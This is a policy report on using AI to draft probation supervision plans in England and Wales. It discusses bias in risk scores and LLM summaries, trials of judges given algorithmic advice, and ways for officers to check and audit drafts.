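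Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, built separate experimental models for men and women from the records of 274,811 people. They found no significant benefit from adding data held by two local police forces, although those data covered only 8.7% of the people studied. This weakens the case for using more police records in probation scores, at least until someone tests a larger set. They also recommend including incidents in prison. Those records depend on what prison staff notice and write down, so they would need their own checks for unequal enforcement.

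### COMPAS and the fairness trade-off

The best-known dispute about bias in risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk, and that white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than their Black counterparts to have been labelled low risk. The supplier, then called Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

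Both claims can be true at once. Suppose a tool sorts 100 people in Group X and 100 in Group Y into high and low risk. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 10% of those labelled low risk, so the labels are equally well calibrated.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 60 people, 36 reoffend | 20 people, 12 reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 40 people, 4 reoffend | 80 people, 8 reoffend |
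| Overall reoffending (the base rate) | 40% | 20% |
| False alarms: share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 24 of 60, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| Misses: share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 4 of 40, or 10% | 8 of 20, or 40% |

Someone in Group X who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high risk as a similar person in Group Y. A developer could instead equalise the error rates, so that the tool labelled 75% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else as high risk in both groups. The high-risk label would then be correct for 30 of the 42 people labelled in Group X (71%) and 15 of the 31 in Group Y (48%).

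The general rule follows from the definitions:

false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and m is the miss rate. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false alarm rates must also differ, unless the tool's high-risk labels are never wrong.

The ministry's published tables compare calibration and ranking between groups, but not false alarm rates, which ProPublica compared. Base rates also depend on how officials count. People of Mixed ethnicity had the highest reoffending rate in the revalidation. *Reoffending*, a page on the government's Ethnicity facts and figures website, includes them in an "other" category, which had the lowest rate in the year to March 2022, at 16.8%, compared with 26.6% for white people. The page uses a one-year follow-up and includes children, so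 both results could be correct.

Which kind of equality matters more depends on what the label leads to. A false alarm does little harm if a high-risk label leads to an offer of help with housing. But if it leads to a curfew, people who would never have reoffended lose some freedom, and an agency should care a great deal whether one group bears most of those mistakes. Neither kind of equality corrects the records, and in the feedback example the base rates differed only because officers had detected more in one group.

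### Changing only the person's sex

An LLM can introduce bias of its own by describing similar people differently. Researchers can test for this by changing one characteristic in a record, leaving everything else the same, and comparing the LLM's outputs. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics did this with real social care records from a London local authority in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people (361 women and 256 men) and used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the gender reversed. Software then checked that the two versions matched sentence by sentence, apart from gendered words.

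Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, while BART and T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Rickman compared how positive the summaries were, how often they mentioned subjects such as health, and which words they used.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | No significant gender difference on any measure |
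| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | More negative summaries for men, with more words about physical health, mental health and appearance |
| BART | Small differences in tone, in opposite directions on the two measures used; more subjective language about men |
| T5 | Small differences in tone, slightly more positive for men |

Local Government Lawyer reports on a study in which Gemma's summaries used "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. In an example from the study given in Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, Gemma called her "independent" despite her limitations.

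Such differences matter in social care because councils allocate help according to need. In probation, either kind of description could harm people. Someone described as having "complex" needs might get more support or stricter supervision, while someone described as "independent" might miss out on treatment.

Measuring tone is difficult. Rickman rejected a third measure because it scored the original records differently when only the gender had changed. The two remaining measures were barely correlated (0.09), so the word counts are easier to interpret.

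The results apply to the model versions tested. Google said that Gemma was in its third generation by the time the press covered the study, and current models may do better or worse. But two models released in the same year gave quite different results, so an agency can't assume that a newer model is fair.

A probation version of the test should compare recommendations as well as summaries. Testers could generate 20 plans from the record of Daniel, the invented case from earlier, then change his name and stated ethnicity and generate 20 more. With only one plan in each set, any difference might be due to chance. They would count the appointments, curfews and offers of treatment in each set, then repeat the comparison with hundreds of other records.

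Some characteristics are harder to change in test records than others. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence, because reversing the gender would have described a different situation. Excluding such records in probation would remove a large part of the caseload. Craik and colleagues report that 46% of people with a full OASys assessment were current or former perpetrators of domestic violence. Changing ethnicity avoids this problem, but testers must then decide which related details to change as well, such as any mentions of the person's language, place of worship or relatives abroad.

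An LLM could get a perfect result on this test and still reproduce the effects of biased policing. If police had stopped Daniel more often because he was Black, changing "Black" to "white" would leave every stop in his file, and the LLM could recommend the same closer supervision for both versions because of those stops.

### Services designed for the majority

Men made up 86% of the people in the revalidation. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that systems based mainly on data about men may recommend unsuitable supervision or treatment for women. For example, a planning system that ranks programmes by how many past participants completed them would have little data on a women's programme with 15 former participants. It may therefore rank a large mixed group higher, even for a woman who is afraid of the men there.

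People with learning disabilities face similar problems. An OASys screening test suggested that 31% of people with a full assessment probably had learning disabilities or related difficulties. Many of them would find a plan built around workbooks and a smartphone app harder to follow, and each failure could count as non-compliance. The formula for predicting serious violence was also less accurate at ranking this group by risk, with a C-index of 0.697, compared with 0.746 for people without those difficulties.

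Existing licence conditions show other patterns that a planning system could copy. In Lymperopoulou's data, 57.5% of white British people were required to take part in a programme, compared with 35.0% of black African people. The percentages don't account for differences in offences, so they don't prove that anyone missed out on help. But an LLM given past plans as examples could learn to suggest fewer programmes for black African people, even if nobody decided that it should.

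### Whether human plans are fairer

Supporters of AI planning can reply that officers are biased and inconsistent too, and that software can at least be audited. The first point is sound, since human assessors wrote the gang labels that prisoners complained about, and competent officers can differ over the same case. Setchi and colleagues cite research from more than 30 countries suggesting that structured, data-driven tools predict violent reoffending better than clinical judgement alone. That is good evidence for using risk formulas, but it doesn't show that an LLM would write fairer plans. A tool can also be more accurate overall and still be less accurate for one group.

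Software is easier to test for bias than officers are. Rickman could give a model the same record twice with the gender changed, whereas an officer would recognise the second copy. To compare officers with software fairly, researchers would need to give the two versions to different officers, chosen at random, and measure bias in the same way. Bias in one widely used model would affect far more people than bias in one officer, but correcting the model would help all of them at once.

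An audit is only useful if somebody carries it out and acts on it, and the Ministry of Justice's record on this is mixed. The revalidation found that a formula for predicting contact sexual offences had predicted a reoffending rate of about 1.1% among men with a history of sexual offending, when the actual rate was 2.2%. In a freedom of information response, the ministry confirmed that it had updated its sexual reoffending predictor as a result. But OGRS3, which the ministry had built from data on people in early 2002, was still in use when the analysts published their findings in 2024. The ministry had developed newer general predictors years before but hadn't introduced them because of pressure on resources.

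Independent auditors also need data. Police Professional's *Behind the numbers* reports critics' complaint that they can't get the information they need to evaluate OASys. The ministry responds that outside evaluation would require access to personal data, including ethnicity. This is a reason for strict controls, but not a convincing one for ruling out independent audits. Lymperopoulou, a university researcher, used the Office for National Statistics' secure research service to analyse linked ministry records that included ethnicity. A similar arrangement for risk scores and draft plans would let outsiders test them without taking copies away.

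About 10% of the people in the ministry's revalidation had no recorded ethnicity. Their reoffending rate was 28.1%, far below the overall 46.5%, so leaving them out could distort comparisons between ethnic groups.

### Correcting and monitoring bias

Removing a sensitive characteristic from the data is simple but often does little to reduce bias. The OGRS3 inputs that Statewatch lists do not include ethnicity, but they do include previous sanctions and age at first sanction, both of which depend partly on policing. Removing those as well would probably make the scores much less accurate, since criminal history is among the strongest predictors. Removing sex could harm women. A formula that gave everyone the average risk of serious violence, 1.68%, would put women's risk at about three times their recorded rate.

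The case for hiding characteristics from an LLM is stronger. Software could replace names and gendered words before the LLM summarises a record, and restore them afterwards. This might reduce the differences that Rickman found. Notes about pregnancy or a women's refuge would still reveal the person's sex, but removing those notes could make the plan unsafe.

Developers could also correct the outcomes that a model learns from. In the feedback example, dividing each group's recorded first-year breaches by its detection rate gives the true number, which is 300 for both groups (120 ÷ 0.4 and 180 ÷ 0.6). Real detection rates are unknown, but an agency could estimate the difference between groups by making the same number of random curfew checks in each. It could also train models on offences that are usually discovered without probation monitoring, and leave out missed appointments.

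Separate validation for each group is essential, but small numbers limit what it can show. The formula for contact sexual offences had a C-index of 0.356 for men of Mixed ethnicity, worse than guessing, but only three of those 153 men had reoffended, so the result is almost no evidence about the formula's accuracy. About 60 of the women in the revalidation committed serious violence, too few to examine Black women or young women separately. Combining several years of data would increase these numbers.

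If validation finds a gap, adjusting the scores is not always the right response. Matching the formula to recorded serious violence by Black people would raise their average score by more than half, and many would face closer supervision. If unequal charging caused part of the gap, the adjustment would build that inequality into every later plan. Before adjusting the scores, the ministry would need to compare how police and prosecutors handle similar incidents involving Black and white suspects.

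Once a planning system is in use, the agency should compare the appointments, restrictions, offers of treatment, recalls and early endings that different groups receive. It should make each comparison with and without adjusting for risk scores, because an unadjusted gap may reflect real differences in risk, and adjusting can hide bias in the scores. Comparing the system's drafts with the plans that officers adopt would show whether a gap came from the software or from the officers' changes.

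McClory-Tiarks and colleagues recommend a published checklist for AI in probation that would allow an agency to withdraw a system if it caused harm. For bias, the agency would need to decide in advance how large a gap between groups would trigger an investigation and who could suspend the software. Those decisions would be much harder to make fairly once thousands of officers relied on the software.

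## How a probation officer can check a draft plan

The Ministry of Justice has promised that AI will support human judgement. For supervision plans, keeping that promise depends on a probation officer who reads the draft critically and can change or reject it. Experiments in American courts suggest that a person who makes the final decision can stop some of a tool's mistakes, but won't necessarily decide better with the tool than without it.

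### What an officer needs in order to disagree

An officer needs the authority to reject a draft and write a plan without it. Officers in England and Wales would probably have that authority formally, since the named officer is already responsible for the finished plan, but small features of the software could weaken it. For example, if accepting a draft takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation and a manager's approval, a busy officer has a reason to accept drafts they have doubts about.

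Checking also takes time. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that heavy workloads could worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out. They add that checking outputs carefully can increase the user's paperwork. Officers are already overloaded, so if managers introduce drafts without setting aside time to review them, many officers will probably skim them.

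The officer must be able to open the whole case record, including anything the software didn't read, such as a scanned letter or a report that arrived yesterday. A summary written by the same software can't replace the record, because it may have the same gaps as the draft.

Officers need to know which records an LLM uses, how far back those records go and what mistakes testers have found, but they don't need to understand its mathematics. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite research suggesting that professionals may lack the technical knowledge to question complex outputs, and they worry that officers will have to defend results they can't explain. Public documentation can also be incomplete when a tool is already in use, as with the Ministry of Justice's unfinished transparency record for Justice Transcribe.

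Officers also need to know that they won't be punished for reasonably disagreeing with the software. Suppose an officer drops a curfew that the software recommended, and the person then hurts someone. Investigators will soon find the recorded override. If the officer keeps an unnecessary curfew and the person loses a night job, there may be no inquiry. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues expect this pressure to be strongest in high-risk cases. Managers could reduce it by judging decisions on what the officer knew at the time, and by questioning accepted recommendations that caused harm as closely as overrides that did.

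### Working through a draft

The invented case of Daniel shows what a proper check involves. His draft plan relies on his partner, Leanne, for support, leaves out a recent police visit to their flat, and would put him under closer supervision because of an old entry about his housing.

Daniel's officer starts with the facts with the largest consequences. She compares each legal requirement with the licence, word for word, then checks the entries behind the risk score. She finds that "no stable housing" is out of date. Without that entry, his score falls below the cut-off for closer supervision and no longer justifies the extra appointments.

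The officer opens the source for each claim about a person and reads the text around it. The six notes linked to the sentence about Leanne show that she has helped Daniel keep appointments, but not that she agreed to help supervise him or that she feels safe with him.

The officer then looks for what the draft leaves out, which the links can't show her. She reads the last two months of notes in order and runs her own searches. A search for "police" finds the crucial note, which mentions only "the female occupant" and so wouldn't come up in a search for Leanne's name. The note gives the officer good reason to ask the police for the full report and to find a safe way of speaking to Leanne alone, though it doesn't prove that Daniel hurt anyone. Until she has done both, she removes Leanne from the plan as a helper.

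For each restriction, the officer needs to check whether the licence already allows it or someone else must approve it, and whether a milder measure would do. She should also ask what the restriction would change. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about cash bail, the money an American court may require before releasing someone awaiting trial. Bail can prevent a crime, but it makes no difference to people who would stay out of trouble or be rearrested either way. It can also provoke a crime that wouldn't otherwise have happened, which Imai and colleagues call "backlash".

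A probation restriction can also backfire. Suppose the draft proposes asking for an evening curfew. For many people on licence, that would be a fairly minor burden, but it would keep Daniel in the flat with Leanne every night and could put her in more danger.

The officer also has to check whether the plan reflects what Daniel told her. She compares its goals with his account and discusses the plan with him, leaving out the police information and anything else that could endanger Leanne. He may point out that the Saturday appointments clash with his daughter's visits. The officer doesn't have to grant every request, but the plan should show what he asked for and, if she refused, why.

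The officer's record of the check can be short. It should state which claims she changed, the evidence for each change, and her reasons for accepting the most important recommendations. If only rejections need reasons, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, and a later reader can't tell whether she considered a recommendation before accepting it.

### What happened when judges saw risk scores

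Researchers have tested algorithmic advice in real criminal cases in two randomized American trials. Both used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation about release.

The first trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests. Judges received the PSA in about half the cases, chosen at random. The researchers also calculated it for the other half but didn't show it to the judges.

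The team counted two kinds of mistake by judges: demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. The first is hard to count because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves this problem because the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both halves, apart from chance. If judges with the PSA give signature bonds to more of those people, they must be demanding unnecessary bail from correspondingly fewer.

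Imai and colleagues used a similar design for 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there made the initial decision from written files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The table shows how often judges agreed with the PSA in each trial:

| Share of cases | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both favoured release without cash bail | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
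| Judge more lenient than PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge harsher than PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Neither favoured release without cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In Dane County, seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the rate of either kind of mistake. The judges were not reliably right when they overrode it. They still did better than the PSA would have done alone, because it was too harsh and would have led to more unnecessary bail. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama 3, and its decisions would also have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' did. The trial data were interim, and current models may do better.

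The preference for the judges depends partly on how one weighs the two mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine them in a single measure:

total harm = share wrongly released + ℓ × share given unnecessary bail

Here ℓ is how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a wrongful release. For new violent crime, the judges were clearly better than the PSA alone if ℓ was at least 0.35, meaning that unnecessary bail was at least about a third as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit a violent crime. For missed court dates, ℓ had to be at least 1.63. The results were unclear below those values, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any value tested.

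In Utah, the advice raised the share of defendants whom judges released without cash bail from 18.3% to 23.6%, a change many people would welcome. Imai and colleagues find that the case for showing judges the PSA is generally stronger if one thinks cash bail itself does more harm. Someone who thinks bail does defendants little harm could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

### When advice and overrides help

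*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a wider range of research on judges and risk scores, and some of it is encouraging. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw algorithmic advice predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who didn't, though less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. In another experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

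A review of 22 observational studies found that risk assessment tools were associated with less imprisonment and less reoffending. The odds ratio for imprisonment was 0.63, which would lower a rate of 40% to about 30%. For reoffending it was 0.85, which would lower a rate of 40% to about 36%. These would be worthwhile gains, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the tools may not have caused them.

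Studies of overrides help explain why results vary. Angelova and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, examined 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Those judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges involving an adult victim or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict future misconduct. The better judges seem to have been more skilled at picking out useful facts that the score left out. This supports giving probation officers the full record, but also suggests that access alone won't make every override a good one.

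Overrides can also introduce bias. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for black people. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures. An agency could miss such bias if it treated every override as a sign of sound independent judgment.

### Why a written plan may be harder to check

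Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence so far that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In Virginia, the algorithm's influence declined over time. This gives good reason to doubt that people will do whatever a computer recommends.

It is less reassuring for supervision plans, because a judge who rejects a recommendation of cash bail can immediately choose a signature bond, while an officer who rejects a plan has to write another one. The judge also knows the alternative, whereas an officer reading Daniel's draft may not know that a police visit is missing from it. And judges do sometimes rely heavily on other people's advice. An older study cited in the same review found that judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

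No published experiment appears to have given probation officers AI-written plans with known errors and counted how many they caught. The nearest evidence comes from benefits and social work. The chatbot trial with American benefits caseworkers shows that professionals can gain from an LLM's advice, but answering questions about benefits is quite different from noticing what a long document omits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with social workers show that checking practices vary widely, but not how many errors each practice would catch.

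The experiment probation needs would be fairly simple. Researchers could give officers realistic drafts with planted errors, randomly vary the time and tools available for checking, and compare the finished plans. They would also need some officers to write plans from the same records without a draft, because AI drafts might prevent some errors while introducing others.

### Designs for the review screen

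Developers can make checking easier, although no design would deal with every kind of error. Daniel's draft illustrates the differences:

| Design | Would it reveal the missed police visit? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Officer writes first | Yes, if she reads the recent notes before writing | Writing time in every case |
| Source for each claim | No, because the linked notes are genuine | Time spent opening links |
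| Several options | Probably not, because each option uses the same selected notes | More text to read |
| Flags for conflicts and gaps | Yes, if the software searches notes the draft didn't use | False alarms |
| Second reader | Yes, if the reader goes back to the case record | Another officer's time |
| No AI drafting on danger to others | Yes, if the officer investigates Leanne's safety herself | Less time saved |

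The argument for writing first comes from research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments that found anchoring among judges. A claim may also continue to influence people after they reject it. Calder and colleagues note that magistrates must disregard evidence they rule inadmissible, but could still be influenced by having heard it. An officer who reads that Leanne is a "source of support" may likewise keep thinking of her that way after deleting the phrase.

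Writing a full plan first would remove most of the reason for having a draft. A reasonable compromise is for the officer to spend a few minutes noting who could be in danger and what the person on probation most needs, then read the draft alongside those notes. The anchoring research makes this worth trying, but it doesn't show how well a short note would keep an officer from being swayed by a persuasive five-page plan.

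Links to sources are a better-supported defence against invented facts. Calder and colleagues explain that making an LLM work from retrieved documents, which it can cite, improves accuracy and reduces invented facts but doesn't eliminate them. The links should open the original note with the surrounding entries visible, because an accurate sentence can be misleading out of context.

Offering several plans could make the officer's choices more visible. For example, one plan might require fewer appointments to protect Daniel's job, while another requires more. The Utah trial showed that the better choice can depend on how one weighs different harms, and software shouldn't obscure this by recommending only one plan. But there is little direct evidence that choosing among several plans makes people check more carefully. Officers may just pick the first or middle option.

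Software flags are the most promising way to deal with omissions. Calder and colleagues describe a possible police tool that would compare a witness statement with the points needed to prove an offence and list any that the statement doesn't cover. A probation version could list recent police contact, conflicting addresses or a missing child safety check. Medicine offers some evidence that software can find omissions. Lin and colleagues tested a method on hospital summaries, and doctors confirmed just over half of the omissions it rated most likely. The rest were potential false alarms, and officers who see too many of those may stop reading the flags. Officers may also take the absence of flags as proof that nothing is missing.

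Having a second officer read the plan could be useful in high-risk cases because people notice different things, as the doctors' disagreements in the same hospital study suggest. But an officer who knows that a colleague has approved a plan may just approve it too, so the second officer should read the original draft and the case record before seeing the first officer's changes.

An agency could also bar AI from drafting certain parts of a plan. The strongest candidates are the judgement about serious harm, limits on contact with children, any claim that a partner or relative is safe, and a recommendation to recall someone to prison. The main reason is how serious a mistake could be, since there is little evidence about where AI advice is least accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that it would be best to show judges the PSA only in cases with relatively high risk scores and a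 flag for violence, and that doing so would lower the overall error rate by only about one percentage point. So it would be wrong to assume that advice is always useful in low-risk cases and harmful in high-risk ones.

### The price of a quick check

All of these safeguards compete for the time that the software is supposed to save. Suppose that an agency produces 1,000 drafts and 80 of them contain one serious error each. The number of errors in the final plans is:

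errors remaining = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an agency produces 1,000 draft plans, and 80 of them (8%) contain a serious error. If officers spend 40 minutes checking each draft and catch 70% of the errors, 24 reach final plans. If they spend five minutes and catch only 40%, 48 do. The shorter review saves 35 minutes a draft, or about 583 hours in total, but 24 more serious errors reach final plans. To prevent that increase while using the shorter review, the agency would have to halve the error rate in its drafts, from 8% to 4%.

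A mixed approach would spend the time where errors are most common. Suppose that 200 of the drafts are for high-risk cases and contain 40 of the 80 errors:

| Review time | Total hours | Errors caught | Errors in final plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes for every draft | 667 | 56 | 24 |
| 5 minutes for every draft | 83 | 32 | 48 |
| 40 minutes for high-risk cases, 5 minutes for the rest | 200 | 44 | 36 |

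The mixed approach prevents half of the additional errors and still saves 467 hours. But it depends on the agency correctly identifying the high-risk cases before the review. Daniel's corrected score would put him in the quick group, where his officer might miss the police note. Recent police contact should therefore trigger a full review whatever the score.

These figures are invented, but they give an idea of how much staff time proper checking might take nationally. Spending an extra 35 minutes on one plan for each of the 166,853 people under supervision in the community in March 2025 would take about 97,000 hours, or around 61 full-time posts at 1,600 working hours a year. At the same invented error rates, the extra checking would stop about 4,000 serious errors. The service hoped to free the equivalent of about 1,700 staff through digital and process changes, so it could find time for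 the longer check if the drafts saved substantial time elsewhere.

Forty minutes is also only about 9% of the 7.2 hours that officers said an initial assessment and plan took them. Much of that time goes on interviewing the person and reading the record, which an officer still has to do. Before setting a target, the Probation Service would need to measure how much of the 7.2 hours a draft could save, rather than rely on an assumed saving like the one behind the Ministry of Justice's estimate for Justice Transcribe. If managers build the expected saving into staffing plans before anyone has timed the review, officers will have to make up the time by checking less.

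### Measuring whether officers catch errors

The share of drafts that officers accept is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of how well they check them. In Dane County, judges agreed with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that officers are checking drafts well. If 80 of 1,000 drafts contain serious errors, an officer who finds every error will reject those 80 and accept 92%. An officer who rejects 80 drafts at random will also accept 92%, but will catch only six or seven of the faulty drafts on average. Counting edits has the same weakness, since an officer can rewrite every heading and still miss an error involving a police visit. Star ratings don't help much, because officers who have missed an error have no reason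 to rate the tool lower.

An agency can directly measure how often officers catch errors by adding known mistakes to draft plans, such as a wrong exclusion zone or a missing threat, and recording whether officers find them. If officers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of about seven percentage points either way. The safest method is to use copies of closed cases, so that a planted error can't reach a real plan. Officers may be more careful if they know they are being tested, so the agency should mix the test drafts into ordinary work where it can do so safely.

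Telling officers what they missed could also improve their checking. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people without legal training predicted reoffending considerably more accurately in a study that gave them immediate feedback than in studies that did not. Probation officers may wait months to learn that a plan was wrong, and may never learn that a restriction was unnecessary. Managers should use records of what officers missed to improve training and software, because using them to rank or discipline staff would give officers good reason to flag everything.

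Planted errors only cover mistakes that testers thought of. To find others, experienced officers can re-review a random sample of drafts using the full case record, without knowing what the first officer decided. Comparing their findings also gives an estimate of how many errors both readers missed. Suppose that the first officers found 56 errors in a sample of 1,000 drafts and the re-reviewers found 40, including 28 that the first officers had also found. The first officers therefore caught 28 of the re-reviewers' 40, or 70%. If they caught 70% of all errors, the total is:

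56 × 40 ÷ 28 = 80

The two readers found 68 different errors between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes the two checks are independent. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, as a vague note about "the female occupant" might be, the true total will be higher.

Override audits cover the opposite risk, that officers are making good drafts worse. Auditors should sample accepted and rejected recommendations, read the recorded reasons and check them against the evidence available at the time. They should also count how often officers made plans stricter and how often more lenient. When judges disagreed with the PSA, they were usually more lenient in Dane County and harsher in Utah, so the overall disagreement rate would hide the most important difference between the two places.

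Auditors can't judge an override only by its outcome, because nobody knows what would have happened if the officer had followed the recommendation. They should also compare overrides for people of different ethnic groups with similar records, since the Virginia study suggests that human corrections can add a bias that wasn't in the recommendation.

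## Professional judgement and the relationship with the person supervised

An officer can check a draft plan thoroughly and still understand the case less well than if she had written the plan herself. To write one, she has to work out which problem to tackle first, what would make the person more dangerous and who would notice. If she can't answer one of these questions, she learns what to ask next. Suppose the draft for Daniel had correctly included the police visit and an instruction to speak to Leanne. His officer could approve it without thinking about how the shouting, the drug use and his daughter's Saturday visits might be connected.

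This matters because plans have to change when circumstances do. If Daniel loses his flat in week six, his officer will need to know why the plan put drug treatment before job-hunting to decide whether it still should. In HM Inspectorate of Probation's *PI2026 pilot inspections*, which tested new methods in three areas, inspectors praised officers who understood people's lives, recognised emerging risks and adapted plans to new information. These were selected examples of good work, so they don't show that officers adapt a plan better if they wrote it.

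### How officers use existing tools

American research suggests that many probation officers don't do much of their thinking on paper, though the argument for writing plans by hand assumes they do. Viglione, Rudes and Taxman's *Misalignment in Supervision* looked at two adult probation settings where officers almost always completed the risk and needs assessment but rarely linked the scores to important supervision decisions. Officers instead explored risks and needs by talking to people, either for 20 to 45 minutes or for three to ten minutes, according to a summary on the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Danielle Rudes* page. A later study, *The Risk-Need-Responsivity Model*, used 1,084 hours of ethnographic data and also found that officers rarely consulted the assessment when they wrote case plans or referred people to treatment.

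Dyck, Campbell and Wershler found a similar gap in written plans in Atlantic Canada. Their 2018 study, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Building a bridge between assessment and practice*, covered 136 randomly selected people under supervision. The assessment tool predicted reoffending well, but only 44.1% of the plans followed the risk principle and only 59.6% followed the need principle. Officers referred high-risk people to more services than low-risk people, but were less likely to target the problems behind high-risk people's offending.

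Of the people whose plans followed both principles, 26.5% reoffended, compared with 60.6% of those whose plans followed neither. The difference probably overstates the benefit of a good plan, because the plans that followed the principles most closely tended to be for lower-risk people, who would have reoffended less anyway.

Supporters of AI drafting could argue from these studies that if officers already leave the assessment out of their plans, software that reliably included it would fix a known fault with little loss of careful thought. A sceptic could reply that officers learn the most useful things in conversation and don't always write them down, so the software would be drafting from the less useful part of what they know.

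Both could be right. It depends on how often officers ignored the assessment for good reasons, and the Canadian files don't show this. Some officers arranged help with work or family problems for people whose assessments showed little need for it. They may have seen these areas as strengths to build on, but they didn't record their reasons.

### Skills that officers lose or never learn

An experienced officer who edits AI drafts all year may get worse at planning from scratch, and a trainee may never learn to do it well. The effect on trainees would be serious in England and Wales, where there are about two trainees for every five qualified probation officers. HM Inspectorate of Probation reported in September that practitioners did not consistently show the curiosity, analytical thinking or confidence needed to understand risk. Those weaknesses arose without AI-written plans, but AI drafts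 could make them harder to notice and give new staff less practice in overcoming them.

No published study appears to have measured skill loss among probation officers who use AI. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without the software before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

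Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment with 52 software developers. Participants used a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it do the work.

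Spotting a growth on a screen and learning a programming library are quite different from planning someone's supervision, so the size of these effects can't be applied to probation. But the effects are a good reason for the Probation Service to test how well officers plan without AI before and after it introduces AI-generated drafts.

Officers would still need some of their most valuable skills if software drafted every plan, because they use those skills face to face. *Examining the links between probation supervision and positive outcomes* (Moore and Burgoine, 2023) cites an analysis that combined several studies of training in relationship skills and in techniques such as problem-solving. The average reoffending rate was 36% among people whose officers had this training and 50% among those whose officers didn't. The skill most at risk from drafting software is turning scattered facts into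 a judgement about what is going on.

As a precaution, trainees could write some plans unaided. If an AI draft saved three hours per plan, having all 2,099 full-time equivalent trainees write ten plans each without one would take about 63,000 extra hours, equivalent to 39 full-time posts for a year. That is a modest amount of time for a service that wants those trainees to manage high-risk cases later.

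### When disagreeing feels risky

An officer may also recognise that a draft is wrong and sign it anyway because she expects to be blamed if she changes it and something goes badly, and more training in spotting errors wouldn't help with that.

Officers don't always follow the tools they have now. Schaefer and Williamson (2018), in *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, surveyed staff and found that various kinds of non-compliance were fairly common. Staff who had served longer or were emotionally exhausted were more likely not to follow the assessment process. Non-compliance can include both a veteran who has good reasons to disagree and a burnt-out colleague who enters whatever is quickest. The link with length of service suggests that new staff may be the least willing to depart from an AI-generated draft.

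A finished plan may also be harder to ignore than a score. In the American studies, an officer could complete the assessment, put it aside and plan the case her own way. If the software writes the plan, she has to delete or rewrite part of it to do the same, and her manager may be able to see the change.

Fear of blame is already a concern in the profession. *The Risk-Need-Responsivity Model* discusses perceived liability as an issue for agencies that want officers to follow research evidence. In the December 2026 issue of *Probation Quarterly*, the Probation Institute's journal, Kelly Grehan asks whether media coverage of serious further offences encourages defensive practice over rehabilitation.

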